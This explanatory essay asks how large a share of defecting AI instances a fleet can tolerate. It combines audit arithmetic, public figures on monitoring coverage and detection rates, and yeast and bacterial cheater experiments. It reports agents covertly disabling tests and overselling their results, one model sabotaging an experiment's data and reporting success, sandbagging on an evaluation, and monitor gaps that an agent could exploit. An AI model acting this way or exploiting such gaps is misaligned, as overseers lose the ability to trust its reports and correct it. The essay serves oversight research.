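# What fraction of defecting agents a large population of AI instances can tolerate

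## Defecting instances, audits and three kinds of limit

The tolerable fraction of defecting agents is the largest share of an AI workforce that can act against the people it serves while the expected harm stays within a stated limit. The question arises because AI companies run a very large number of copies of a single trained model, each on its own task, and no training method yet guarantees that every copy always follows its instructions. Overseers can check some of the work, but checking costs money, so they have to decide how much to check. No established theory yields one number. Experiments on cheating microbes, studies of insect colonies, the game theory of inspection and recent evidence about AI agents are each relevant to part of the problem.

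If a company runs one million copies of one model, can it safely tolerate 0.1% of them, a thousand copies, working against it? The size of the fleet, at least, is realistic. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put the figure at about 7 million human-equivalent workers on the tasks that GPT-5 could do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This rough estimate divides the model's daily output of some 19 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) by the tokens that a day of human work would take. Copies are also cheap to add. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of them.

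Nobody can tell from the percentage alone whether this fleet is safe, because the harm also depends on what the defecting copies can do. The company would lose some money and goodwill if a thousand copies falsely marked customers' complaints as solved, but a thousand copies with the power to delete customers' backups could ruin it in an afternoon.

### Instances, defections and symbols

An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task and its own context, which is the instructions, conversation and tool results available to the model. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, tie an instance to a context window and an initial user, so a chat session is one instance and regenerating a reply starts another. Hardware is a poor guide to the number of instances, because one chip can serve many conversations at once. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) therefore separates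 the model, an abstract function fixed by its architecture and weights, from the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on a single conversation. Counting is still awkward. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, and ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. For auditing it makes eighteen, because each copy has its own task and can go wrong on its own. Instances of one system can behave differently even with identical weights, and Chan and colleagues list users' instructions, hijacking by an attacker and malfunction as reasons.

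An instance defects when it knowingly acts against its instructions or its overseers, so honest errors don't count. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinction, reserving "misalignment" for harm that a system knows its developer did not intend and classing unforeseen harm as a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word more widely, for any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. The narrow sense matters for auditing because a defecting instance, unlike one making honest errors, may deliberately act where nobody is checking.

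| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | Defecting fraction: the share of actions that are defections, or of instances that defect |
| a | Audit rate: the share of actions that auditors examine |
| d | Detection probability: the chance that an audit of a defection recognises it |
| c | Audit cost: the full cost of examining one action, including the follow-up of false alarms |
| h | Harm: the loss from one undetected defection |
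| g | Gain: what a defector wins by defecting |
| s | Sanction: what a defector loses when an audit catches it |

Suppose that each of the million instances takes one important action a day and that 0.1% of those actions are defections. Auditors examine a random tenth of all actions and recognise 80% of the defections they examine. Of the day's 1,000 defections, they examine about 100 and recognise 80, so the other 920 go through. Audits also have a false-positive rate, the share of honest actions that they wrongly flag. At a rate of only 1%, the auditors raise 999 false alarms alongside the 80 real ones. Somebody has to investigate every alarm, which is why c includes the follow-up.

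### One average, two different faults

The fraction f can be the same for populations with different problems. For example, 1% of actions are defections whether 1% of instances always defect or every instance defects 1% of the time.

Suppose auditors sample five actions from each instance, again with a detection probability of 0.8, and each audit is an independent trial. If the defection is concentrated in a few instances, the audits catch 99.97% of them, and shutting those down removes nearly all the defection. If every instance has the same 1% tendency to defect, the audits flag about 4% of the fleet, and the flagged instances are no worse than the rest. Shutting them down achieves nothing, because their replacements have the same weights and the same tendency. Since the fault is in the model, the remedy is to retrain it or take the risky task away from it.

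Biologists know this distinction well. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, observe that a population can show a mixture of behaviours either because its members are of different fixed types or because each member varies its own behaviour. Natural selection acts on the two differently, although some theories treat them as equivalent.

Concentrated defection can occur even among copies of one model. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town in which every agent was a Grok model and could steal, assault others or set fire to buildings. In one of the paper's studies, a single agent committed between 86 and 100% of all crimes. Its prompt had led it to behave this way, so the prompt was the place to look for a remedy.

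Defection can also depend on the task, so that every instance behaves well on 99 kinds of request and defects reliably on the hundredth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this with an elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour, which they estimate by sampling the model's answer many times. They report the share of queries that routinely produce the behaviour separately from the chance that it occurs at least once across a whole deployment, because an average would blur the two. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that wording related to computer code raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers, and that the overall rate masked large differences between questions. In such cases the auditor needs to find the trigger, and sampling evenly across all work is a slow way to do it.

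### Budgets, tipping points and single disasters

How much defection a fleet can stand depends most of all on how harm grows with f.

In the simplest case it grows in proportion, and the limit is a budget. Answering customers' complaints is work of this kind. Write N for the number of actions a day and L for the loss that the company will accept. If audits happen before an action takes effect, and auditors choose actions at random, then

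expected harm = N × f × h × (1 − a × d)

and the tolerable fraction is L / (N × h × (1 − a × d)). Say that each falsely closed complaint costs $20 and the company will accept $10,000 a day. The 920 undetected defections cost $18,400, so 0.1% is too much. The tolerable fraction is 0.054%. With no audits at all it would have been 0.050%. Examining a tenth of everything has bought almost nothing, if all an audit does is stop the action it catches. To make 0.1% tolerable by that route alone, the auditors would have to examine 62.5% of all actions.

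Paul Christiano's essay *Low-stakes alignment* describes when a budget is the right way to think. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. The essay warns that things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which humans understand. A company that sets a budget then does not know how much of it has already been used.

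Harm may instead stay small until f reaches some value and then grow uncontrollably. For example, the same million instances might keep a shared set of notes on the company's customers, each adding one note a day, with enough honest checking to correct 2,000 false notes a day. At f = 0.1%, defectors write 1,000 false notes a day and the checking clears them all. At 0.25% they write 2,500, and the backlog grows by 500 a day. Honest instances that rely on a false note then unknowingly write more false notes. Once that has begun, bringing f back to just under 0.2% no longer clears the backlog. This limit is a tipping point, and a company on the safe side of it may see no sign that it is close. Hammond and colleagues list such phase transitions among the risks of multi-agent systems, and note that errors acceptable in isolation can compound in a network of agents.

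In some work, a single defection is too many. An instance that administers backups, for example, can delete data that nobody can restore. The relevant measure is the chance that at least one defection gets through. Jones and colleagues give the general formula as one minus the product, over all queries, of the chance that each one passes without incident. If every action carries the same independent risk q of an undetected defection, the chance is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For a million actions a day at f = 0.1%, disaster is practically certain on the first day, with or without the audits described above. Holding the chance to 1% a day requires q to be about one in 100 million. Even if auditors examined every action and recognised 99% of defections, f could be no more than one in a million. A limit of 1% a day is still lax, since it adds up to a 97% chance of disaster over a year.

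So for the same model, a defection rate of 0.1% can be nearly twice the limit, well under it, or at least a thousand times too high. Someone who knows the work has to decide which limit applies. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) assigns that decision to experts in the context of use, who list the possible incidents, judge how likely and how severe each would be, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable only after further reduction.

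### What an audit can do

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, distinguish monitoring actions as they occur from auditing them in more depth, usually afterwards. Audit in the broad sense covers both, but the timing determines what an audit can achieve.

An audit can stop an action if it happens before the action takes effect. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested an extreme version in their simulated town, where a fixed rule checked every action and blocked any that counted as a crime. The rule blocked 341 crimes across 18 runs, and none took place. In the symbols above, a and d were both equal to 1. This is possible for a theft or an assault, which the rule can recognise by its form, but not for a misleading message, and much of AI agents' work consists of messages.

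An audit can also deter defection by making it unprofitable in expectation, so that the gain g is not worth the risk of the sanction s. A modest audit rate could then prevent far more defections than it catches. It is unclear whether this works on AI agents. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues let crimes happen and punished them afterwards, the main offender received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. There was a hint of an effect on the other agents. Crime was lower in four of five paired runs when a signed record of every action made proof more certain. These results come from one model, with an offender whose prompt pushed it towards crime, in a test of a system that the researchers had helped to design. They are weak evidence against deterrence in general, but somewhat better evidence that a sanction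 does not override a prompt.

Lastly, an audit can lead to repair, which means using a caught defection to correct the model, and therefore all its copies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had missed and that staff saw during limited, monitored use of a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to keep track of its instructions in long sessions, added a monitor that follows whole sessions, and then restored limited access. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

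Repair changes how many defections a population can tolerate. Catching 80 defections out of 1,000 achieves little if each catch stops one action, but a great deal if any of the 80 leads to a correction that reaches a million instances. Correction takes time, however, and *Low-stakes alignment* identifies the damage that systems can do before retraining as the quantity that has to stay small. If retraining takes thirty days, the example fleet lets through 27,600 defections first. A complaints department can survive that many, but a backup service cannot. A repair can also fail without anyone noticing. *Conditional misalignment* found that after common interventions, a model can pass ordinary tests but still misbehave when a contextual trigger appears.

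### What carries over from organisms and inspectors

Microbes and insects face versions of this problem. Many microbes produce a public good, a benefit that takes resources to produce and that non-producers also enjoy, such as an enzyme that digests food outside the cell. A cheater uses the good without contributing to it. Biologists can count cheaters, vary their share and watch whether the population survives, an experiment nobody would run on a working system such as a bank's computers. Insect colonies offer examples of policing, action by group members that stops another member from profiting by selfish behaviour. Inspection theory addresses the strategic problem of how often to check when checks cost money and the party under inspection can anticipate them. Hammond and colleagues recommend borrowing in this way from the study of evolutionary systems and from the regulation of financial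 markets.

AI instances differ from organisms in ways that determine how far ideas from biology apply to them. Cheaters and cooperators in a microbial population usually have different genes, whereas a million copies of one model share the same weights and any flaw in them. This can lead to correlated defection, in which many instances defect at once from a shared cause, with or without communication. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that when one instance goes wrong in a given context, others are likely to follow. Shared weights also weaken any audit that one copy performs on another. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that a second instance of the same model adds almost no independent evidence. Agents may also collude, meaning that they coordinate with each other or with their auditors against the overseer's interest.

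A microbe that gains from cheating leaves more descendants, so cheating spreads. With AI instances, the operator decides how many run, so a successful defection does not by itself produce more defectors unless its results are used to train a later model. Developers can also retrain every copy together, which has no counterpart in biology.

The last difference is that an instance may have nothing to lose from a sanction. A worker insect loses offspring when the colony destroys its eggs, and a company loses money when it pays a fine, but an instance ends with its task whether or not anyone punishes it. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer can fork or restart an agent at almost no cost, so the sanction falls on something that no longer runs. Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful. They think competent agents pursue goals and will refrain from harmful acts if legal sanctions would, on balance,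 set those goals back. They accept that this works only if the sanction falls on the agent that acted, and they propose a new kind of legal entity largely to make that possible.

Penalties do clearly change the behaviour of software in one setting. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) with pricing programs that learn by trial and error and, left alone, come to collude on high prices. When the experimenters built a penalty for above-average prices into the learning rule, the collusion shrank towards zero as the penalty grew. The penalty was more like a repair than a fine, because it worked by changing the program itself.

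## How often deployed agents misbehave and how much of their work is checked

The example fleet used illustrative values: a defecting fraction (f) of 0.1%, an audit rate (a) of 10% and a detection probability (d) of 80%. Some public figures for f and a in real deployments are now available, nearly all of them about coding agents. There is very little public data on d.

### Misbehaviour in real work

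The most useful outside measurement comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce. It examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model used a rubric to judge each transcript for overselling, where the agent claims more success than it had, and monitor evasion, where it weakens tests or reviews without the user's permission. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

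The 1.9% is a share of sessions, and a session can contain many actions. If a typical session had 100 actions and a bad session had one evasion, about 0.02% of actions would be evasions. Not every severe case is a defection in the narrow sense, because "severe" means that the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, and a careless agent can oversell its work without knowing it. But some agents plainly did know, since they reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. The rubric may also miss some real severe cases, because Zhang tuned it to avoid false alarms in that category.

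The roughly twentyfold gap between the two datasets is perhaps the more important result. Both rates come from the same method, so the gap probably reflects differences in the models, the tasks or the users. A company therefore can't safely assume its f matches the rate measured in someone else's deployment.

OpenAI has published figures on the coding agents that its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's run) over five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. Even if the total was only 20 million trajectories, the moderate alerts amount to 0.005% of them. AiNews reports that the most common kinds of misbehaviour in the same programme, such as deception and getting around restrictions, each affected less than 1% of traffic, which is a much looser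 bound. The two figures are compatible because most minor misbehaviour is not serious enough to trigger a moderate alert.

In one of OpenAI's cases, an agent tried to disguise suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked bad. OpenAI concluded that its prompt had encouraged this. It rewrote the prompt, and similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. So changing the prompt can change f even when the model stays the same.

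Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a set of public oversight metrics. A Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, lists the values for August 2026. Monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, or one in 50,000. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's busiest internal platform alone.

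The 0.002% is only the share that the monitors stopped, not f. With full coverage and no false alarms, f would be 0.002% divided by d, the share of defections the monitors recognise. That gives 0.0025% if d is 80%, and 0.2%, eighty times higher, if d is 1%. False alarms would lower the estimate.

Other disclosures describe individual cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers, among other things, Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. The UK government's AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during cybersecurity tests. Estimating f from such cases also requires a count of the comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.

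### How much of the work monitors see

In March 2026 OpenAI said that its monitor covered more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) gives a less reassuring picture. It describes a three-week study of the monitoring system in July and August by an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked inside OpenAI with access to the system's code and its monitor's prompts, and interviewed about a dozen staff.

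Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives the two organizations' estimates of how much internal agent traffic was monitored. Of the traffic that passed through OpenAI's Responses API, a standard interface to its models, 75 to 94% was eligible for monitoring, counting only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. For internal agents of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the figure was 99.2%. However, the monitoring system skipped "compaction" events, in which software condenses an agent's long history to make room for more. This probably left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July. All these estimates are uncertain, and they exclude a research service whose size METR and Redwood could not determine.

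OpenAI's staff had already noticed the compaction fault and fixed it during the exercise. The company says it has since patched every weakness the pair found that affects its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. Although the March figure and the later ones do not cover exactly the same traffic, a system with nominal coverage above 99% seems to have missed about a tenth of the work for months.

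A gap like this matters more if defectors can find it. If defections are spread randomly across the traffic, a monitor that misses a tenth of the traffic catches a tenth fewer of them, but an agent that knows where the gap is can put all its defections there. During the same period, the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could have postponed inspection indefinitely by continuing to work. The researchers could not check whether any agent had done so.

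Anthropic's 100% probably describes only the systems that the company counted, not every agent it runs. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's offline monitoring, which reviews actions after they happen, did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. It also mentions a gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks that Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company has expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use by its frontier models.

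A monitor can also cover every action but examine few of them closely. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a three-stage commercial monitor for coding agents. Fixed rules settle 55% of actions, for instance by approving anything that only reads data. A cheap model screens the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger model for a decision. The audit rate is 100%, 45% or 6%, depending on what counts as examining an action. Human review is rarer still, at about 50 cases a week at Anthropic according to Park's summary.

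Much less is known about the agents that customers use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that roughly 20% of sessions with the company's coding tool ran on full auto-approve, meaning that the user let the agent act without approving each step. The share rises as users gain experience. These figures measure how often users give up checking actions in advance, but not how many actions they check in the other sessions or afterwards.

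### Whether a monitor recognises what it sees

Companies estimate the detection probability d with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm that a misaligned agent might do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that outsiders cannot work out the real d from what the companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of them reach a human after later filters, which can discard flags. If a monitor flagged 90% of attacks and the filters discarded half of those, the effective d would be 45%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's test was also easier than real deployments.

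GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about its offline monitoring, so there is no public a or d for the internal agents of Google, Meta or xAI. Google and Meta did take part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a secondary summary of that assessment, reports a catch rate of more than 80% for monitors in artificial scenarios. It also reports cheating in 16% of successful test runs on hard tasks, which is not a rate for ordinary work.

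A list of known incidents cannot give d for agents that try to hide, because it would leave out well-hidden defections. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning traces, because current models are still fairly bad at hiding what they do. OpenAI's monitor flagged one incident within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half hours.

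Without a reliable estimate of d, a small number of alerts can mean either few defections or a poor monitor. METR ran into this problem when it assessed Anthropic's claims about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in the previous report. It argued that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and security would probably mitigate much of the harm from remaining misalignment.

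In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training persuaded them much less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

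The review was fairly light. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though the company made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review's reasoning matters more here than its verdict, because reassurance based on limited capability weakens as models improve, whereas a well-measured d would still be useful with the next model.

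### A search aimed at failures

Experiments find much higher rates, which are easy to misread. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, placed models from six companies in simulated jobs and looked for serious misbehaviour. It found agents secretly changing code, helping a user cover up fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened next, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

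In the code scenario, an agent works on a fictional research project at an AI company. The project lead has overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove some of a model's ability to report on itself. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, let the run finish, and reported success. It admitted the change only when the lead asked directly whether anything was missing from its summary.

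The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Models interfered openly far more often. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work in 13 of its 20 runs but told the team.

None of these numbers measures how often deployed agents misbehave. Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately searched for interesting failures and often tailored the details to the models they were working with, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in this scenario. A low rate may only mean that they had not found the version of the scenario in which that model would misbehave. The samples are also small. A result of 11 covert runs out of 20 is compatible with a true rate in this scenario of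 anywhere from about 34% to 74%. The study does show that an average f near zero can coexist with situations in which one model defects about half the time. Estimating a deployment rate from these results would require knowing how often real work resembles the scenario, and nobody has published that.

### Tests that models recognise, and audits that improve

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a model that read during a chemistry test that it would not be deployed if it scored too well, and then deliberately answered only some questions correctly. If models also behave better when they suspect a test, measured rates of misbehaviour will be too low.

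The bias can also run the other way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) analyses four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Believing that nothing was real may have made their behaviour worse. In the summer study, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show which way the bias runs, and a model can suspect a test without saying so.

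One remedy is to build tests from real traffic. AI Productivity's *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations without identifying details, removes the original answer and has an unreleased model write a new one. GPT-5 identified standard tests as evaluations 10% of the time, and these tests less often. Measuring finished sessions, as Zhang did, avoids the problem almost entirely, but is only possible after the agents are deployed.

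The other bias comes from auditors missing incidents. Anthropic found the first three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The scan left out a set of transcripts that should have been included. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That incident had already happened but was still undiscovered when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 in March.

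Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged and found nothing else as severe. This is reassuring about that kind of incident, but the rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 0.002%, while four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million. Most of the added transcripts probably offered no opportunity to break into anything, so the smaller figure is weak evidence of what Claude does when it has one. Similarly, a newer model with a higher published rate than an older one is not necessarily worse, since the audit may have changed along with the model.

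| Quantity | Where, and share of what | Range that public evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| f | Coding sessions in SWE-chat and in Transluce's own traffic (Zhang) | 1.8–1.9% of sessions in SWE-chat and 0.0–0.1% in Transluce's traffic, for each severe behaviour |
| f | OpenAI's internal coding agents | About 0.005% of trajectories or less with moderate alerts; under 1% of traffic for each common misbehaviour |
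| f | Instances that consistently defect | Unknown |
| a | OpenAI's internal agents, automated monitoring (Bot Mutiny) | 75–94% of traffic eligible; about 90% of Codex traffic monitored, May–July 2026 |
| a | Anthropic's internal agents, automated monitoring (Park) | 100% of actions on the systems counted |
| a | Other developers' internal agents; customers' agents | Unknown |
| d | Artificial scenarios (URIBurner) | Over 80% |
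| d | Real defections, especially hidden ones | Unknown |

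## Cheater fractions that microbial populations survive

Experiments on microbes can show how many cheaters a population survives. Some populations do well with more than 90% cheaters, while others collapse with fewer. Measurements of deployed agents cannot show the equivalent limit for a fleet, which is how large the defecting fraction f could grow before the fleet fails.

### Why yeast producers survive among cheaters

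Baker's yeast grows best on the simple sugars glucose and fructose. When it grows on sucrose (table sugar), it makes an enzyme called invertase, which splits sucrose into glucose and fructose in the space between the cell's membrane and its outer wall. The cell that made the enzyme captures only about 1% of these simple sugars, and the rest diffuse away and can be taken up by any nearby cell.

Making invertase takes resources, so a "cheater" strain that lacks the gene for it can avoid that burden by living off its neighbours. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, measured the burden by growing both strains where producers made the enzyme but had no sucrose for it to split. The cheaters had a 4% advantage.

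It might seem that cheaters should always take over, and a simple payoff calculation gives that answer. Let x be the share of producers in the population, r the share of the sugar that a producer keeps, and k the cost of making the enzyme. Measure sugar so that each cell has one unit when every cell is a producer. A producer then has r + (1 − r)x units and a cheater has (1 − r)x. If growth is proportional to sugar, the producer's advantage is

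[r + (1 − r)x − k] − (1 − r)x = r − k

whatever the value of x. With r at 0.01 and k at 0.02, the cheater always does better, even though a population of cheaters alone gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

But growth isn't proportional to sugar. A little sugar makes a large difference to a starving cell and almost none to a well-fed one. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, allowed for this by raising the amount of sugar to a power α below one:

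producer's payoff = [r + (1 − r)x]^α − k

cheater's payoff = [(1 − r)x]^α

As an illustration, suppose α is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same. A lone producer among cheaters has only the 0.01 units it retains, but the square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so its payoff is 0.08, while the cheaters around it get almost nothing. A lone cheater among producers gets 0.995, while the producers get 0.98. Whichever type is rare does better, so neither disappears, and the payoffs are equal when about 6% of the cells are producers.

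Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers whose road is blocked by snow. Clearing the road is worth b to each driver and takes k in labour. If both dig, they split the labour and each gets b − k/2. If only one digs, the digger gets b − k and the other gets b. If neither digs, both get nothing. As long as b is larger than k, a driver does best by digging when the other won't and sitting still when the other will. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (Allen and Nowak, 2013) reports that most of the yeast mixtures in the 2009 experiments settled into coexistence, as this game predicts.

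Predicting which microbes survive, however, requires knowing how fast each type grows alone as well as the payoffs from their interactions. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, point out that the standard equations of evolutionary game theory assume that all types would grow equally fast in isolation. In one of their examples, cheaters eliminate producers when this assumption holds, but the two types coexist under the same payoffs if producers' own growth rate is 50% higher.

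### Normal output with little resilience

Earlier yeast experiments reset the population to a fixed density every day, which hid any effect of cheating on population size. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, let the density vary. Each day they grew yeast in small wells of sucrose medium for 23.5 hours, then diluted each culture 667-fold into fresh medium. A population had to double more than nine times a day to maintain its size. The producer and cheater strains glowed in different colours, so the researchers could count both. They followed 60 cultures with various starting densities and producer shares for five days, or about 50 generations, and another 60 for eight days. A third experiment brought the total to 180 trajectories.

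The cultures that began with enough cells and enough producers spiralled towards a stable mixture of producers and cheaters, and the others died out. In the surviving cultures, density fell when producers were scarce because there was little sugar. At low density, the 1% of sugar that producers retained gave them the advantage, so their share rose. Sugar then became plentiful and the density recovered, after which cheaters again grew faster.

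Whether a culture survives depends on both its density and its share of producers, so no single cheater fraction separates survival from extinction. A share of producers that sustains a dense culture can be too small for a sparse one. The producers' share also rose in cultures that were dying, so tracking only the cheater fraction would have wrongly suggested that they were recovering.

In the stable mixture, 8.6% of the cells were producers and the other 91% were cheaters. The density was about 58,000 cells per microlitre, compared with about 60,000 in populations without cheaters, so by this measure the mixture was almost as productive.

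Sanchez and Gore diluted the cultures 32,000-fold on a single day and then returned to the normal routine. All six populations of pure producers recovered, but all six mixed populations died. After repeating the test with ten strengths of shock, the researchers concluded that pure producers could survive about five times as much dilution as mixed populations.

The number of producers explains much of this. Before the shock, the mixed cultures contained about 5,000 producers per microlitre and the pure cultures nearly 60,000. After the shock, a 200-microlitre well held about 30 producers in the mixed cultures and about 370 in the pure ones. The daily density readings could not show this weakness, probably because they were taken after a full day's growth. A culture that reached its maximum density hours earlier gives the same reading as one that has just reached it.

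Survival also depended on how quickly the dilution increased. When the researchers raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step and kept it there, only one of six mixed populations survived. When they first paused at 1,333-fold for ten days, all six survived. Pure producer populations survived both treatments. The slower change gave the mixed populations time to move to a new equilibrium before the dilution rose again.

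These are small samples, but six survivors against none is unlikely to be chance. Sanchez and Gore expected a temporary change in temperature or acidity to have a similar effect, but they tested only dilution. *Asymmetric migration decreases stability but increases resilience in a heterogeneous metapopulation* (2018), which used the same kind of yeast system, also describes a population that collapses suddenly, rather than shrinking smoothly, when conditions deteriorate and the density of producers falls below a threshold.

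### A population that collapses completely

In other conditions, cheaters destroy the population without any shock. Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on gelatin, a protein it can use only after enzymes cut it up outside the cell. Their cheaters were mutants that never made the enzymes because they could not respond to the chemical signals these bacteria use to detect that enough others are nearby. The cultures grew in a chemostat, a stirred vessel in which fresh medium flows in and culture flows out at the same constant rate. The cells had to double every 5.8 hours to keep pace with the outflow.

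Producers alone maintained a steady density for eight days. In four other cultures, which began with 10% cheaters, the density fell below the limit of detection in three and to about a sixth of the producer-only level in the fourth. The cheater share in the three collapsed cultures levelled off at around 80%, lower than the 91% in the healthy yeast.

The model that Lynn and colleagues fitted to their data shows why producers could not recover. Write F for the growth rate that the available food allows, Q for the fraction of growth that a producer gives up to make enzymes, and D for the rate of outflow. Then

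net growth of producers = (1 − Q)F − D

net growth of cheaters = F − D

The difference is QF, which is never negative, so the cheaters' share can never fall. It stops rising only when producers become too sparse to detect one another and stop making the enzymes. Q then falls to almost zero, but by that time too little food is being released to match the outflow.

Yeast producers have an advantage when rare because they keep some of the sugar they make. In this model of a well-stirred chemostat, producers keep nothing extra, so they have no advantage at any density. Whether producers can recover therefore depends on how much of the good they keep for themselves.

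How much a population suffers from losing its producers depends on whether the good they make is essential. The *Pseudomonas* cheaters hardly grew on gelatin by themselves, so a complete takeover there would nearly stop growth. The yeast cheaters that MacLean and colleagues grew on agar plates could take up sucrose directly, though less efficiently. They managed 0.46 doublings an hour compared with 0.56 for producers, so a complete takeover would slow growth by about a fifth. Sanchez and Gore's yeast did depend on invertase, because they were heavily diluted each day, so the 1% of the sugar that producers keep for themselves is probably the more important difference between their result and the chemostat's.

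The comparison is imperfect because the species, enzymes and feeding schedules all differed, and because faster-growing cheaters evolved during the chemostat runs. Lynn and colleagues also suggest that starting with 10% cheaters may have left no time for helpful mutations to spread among the producers.

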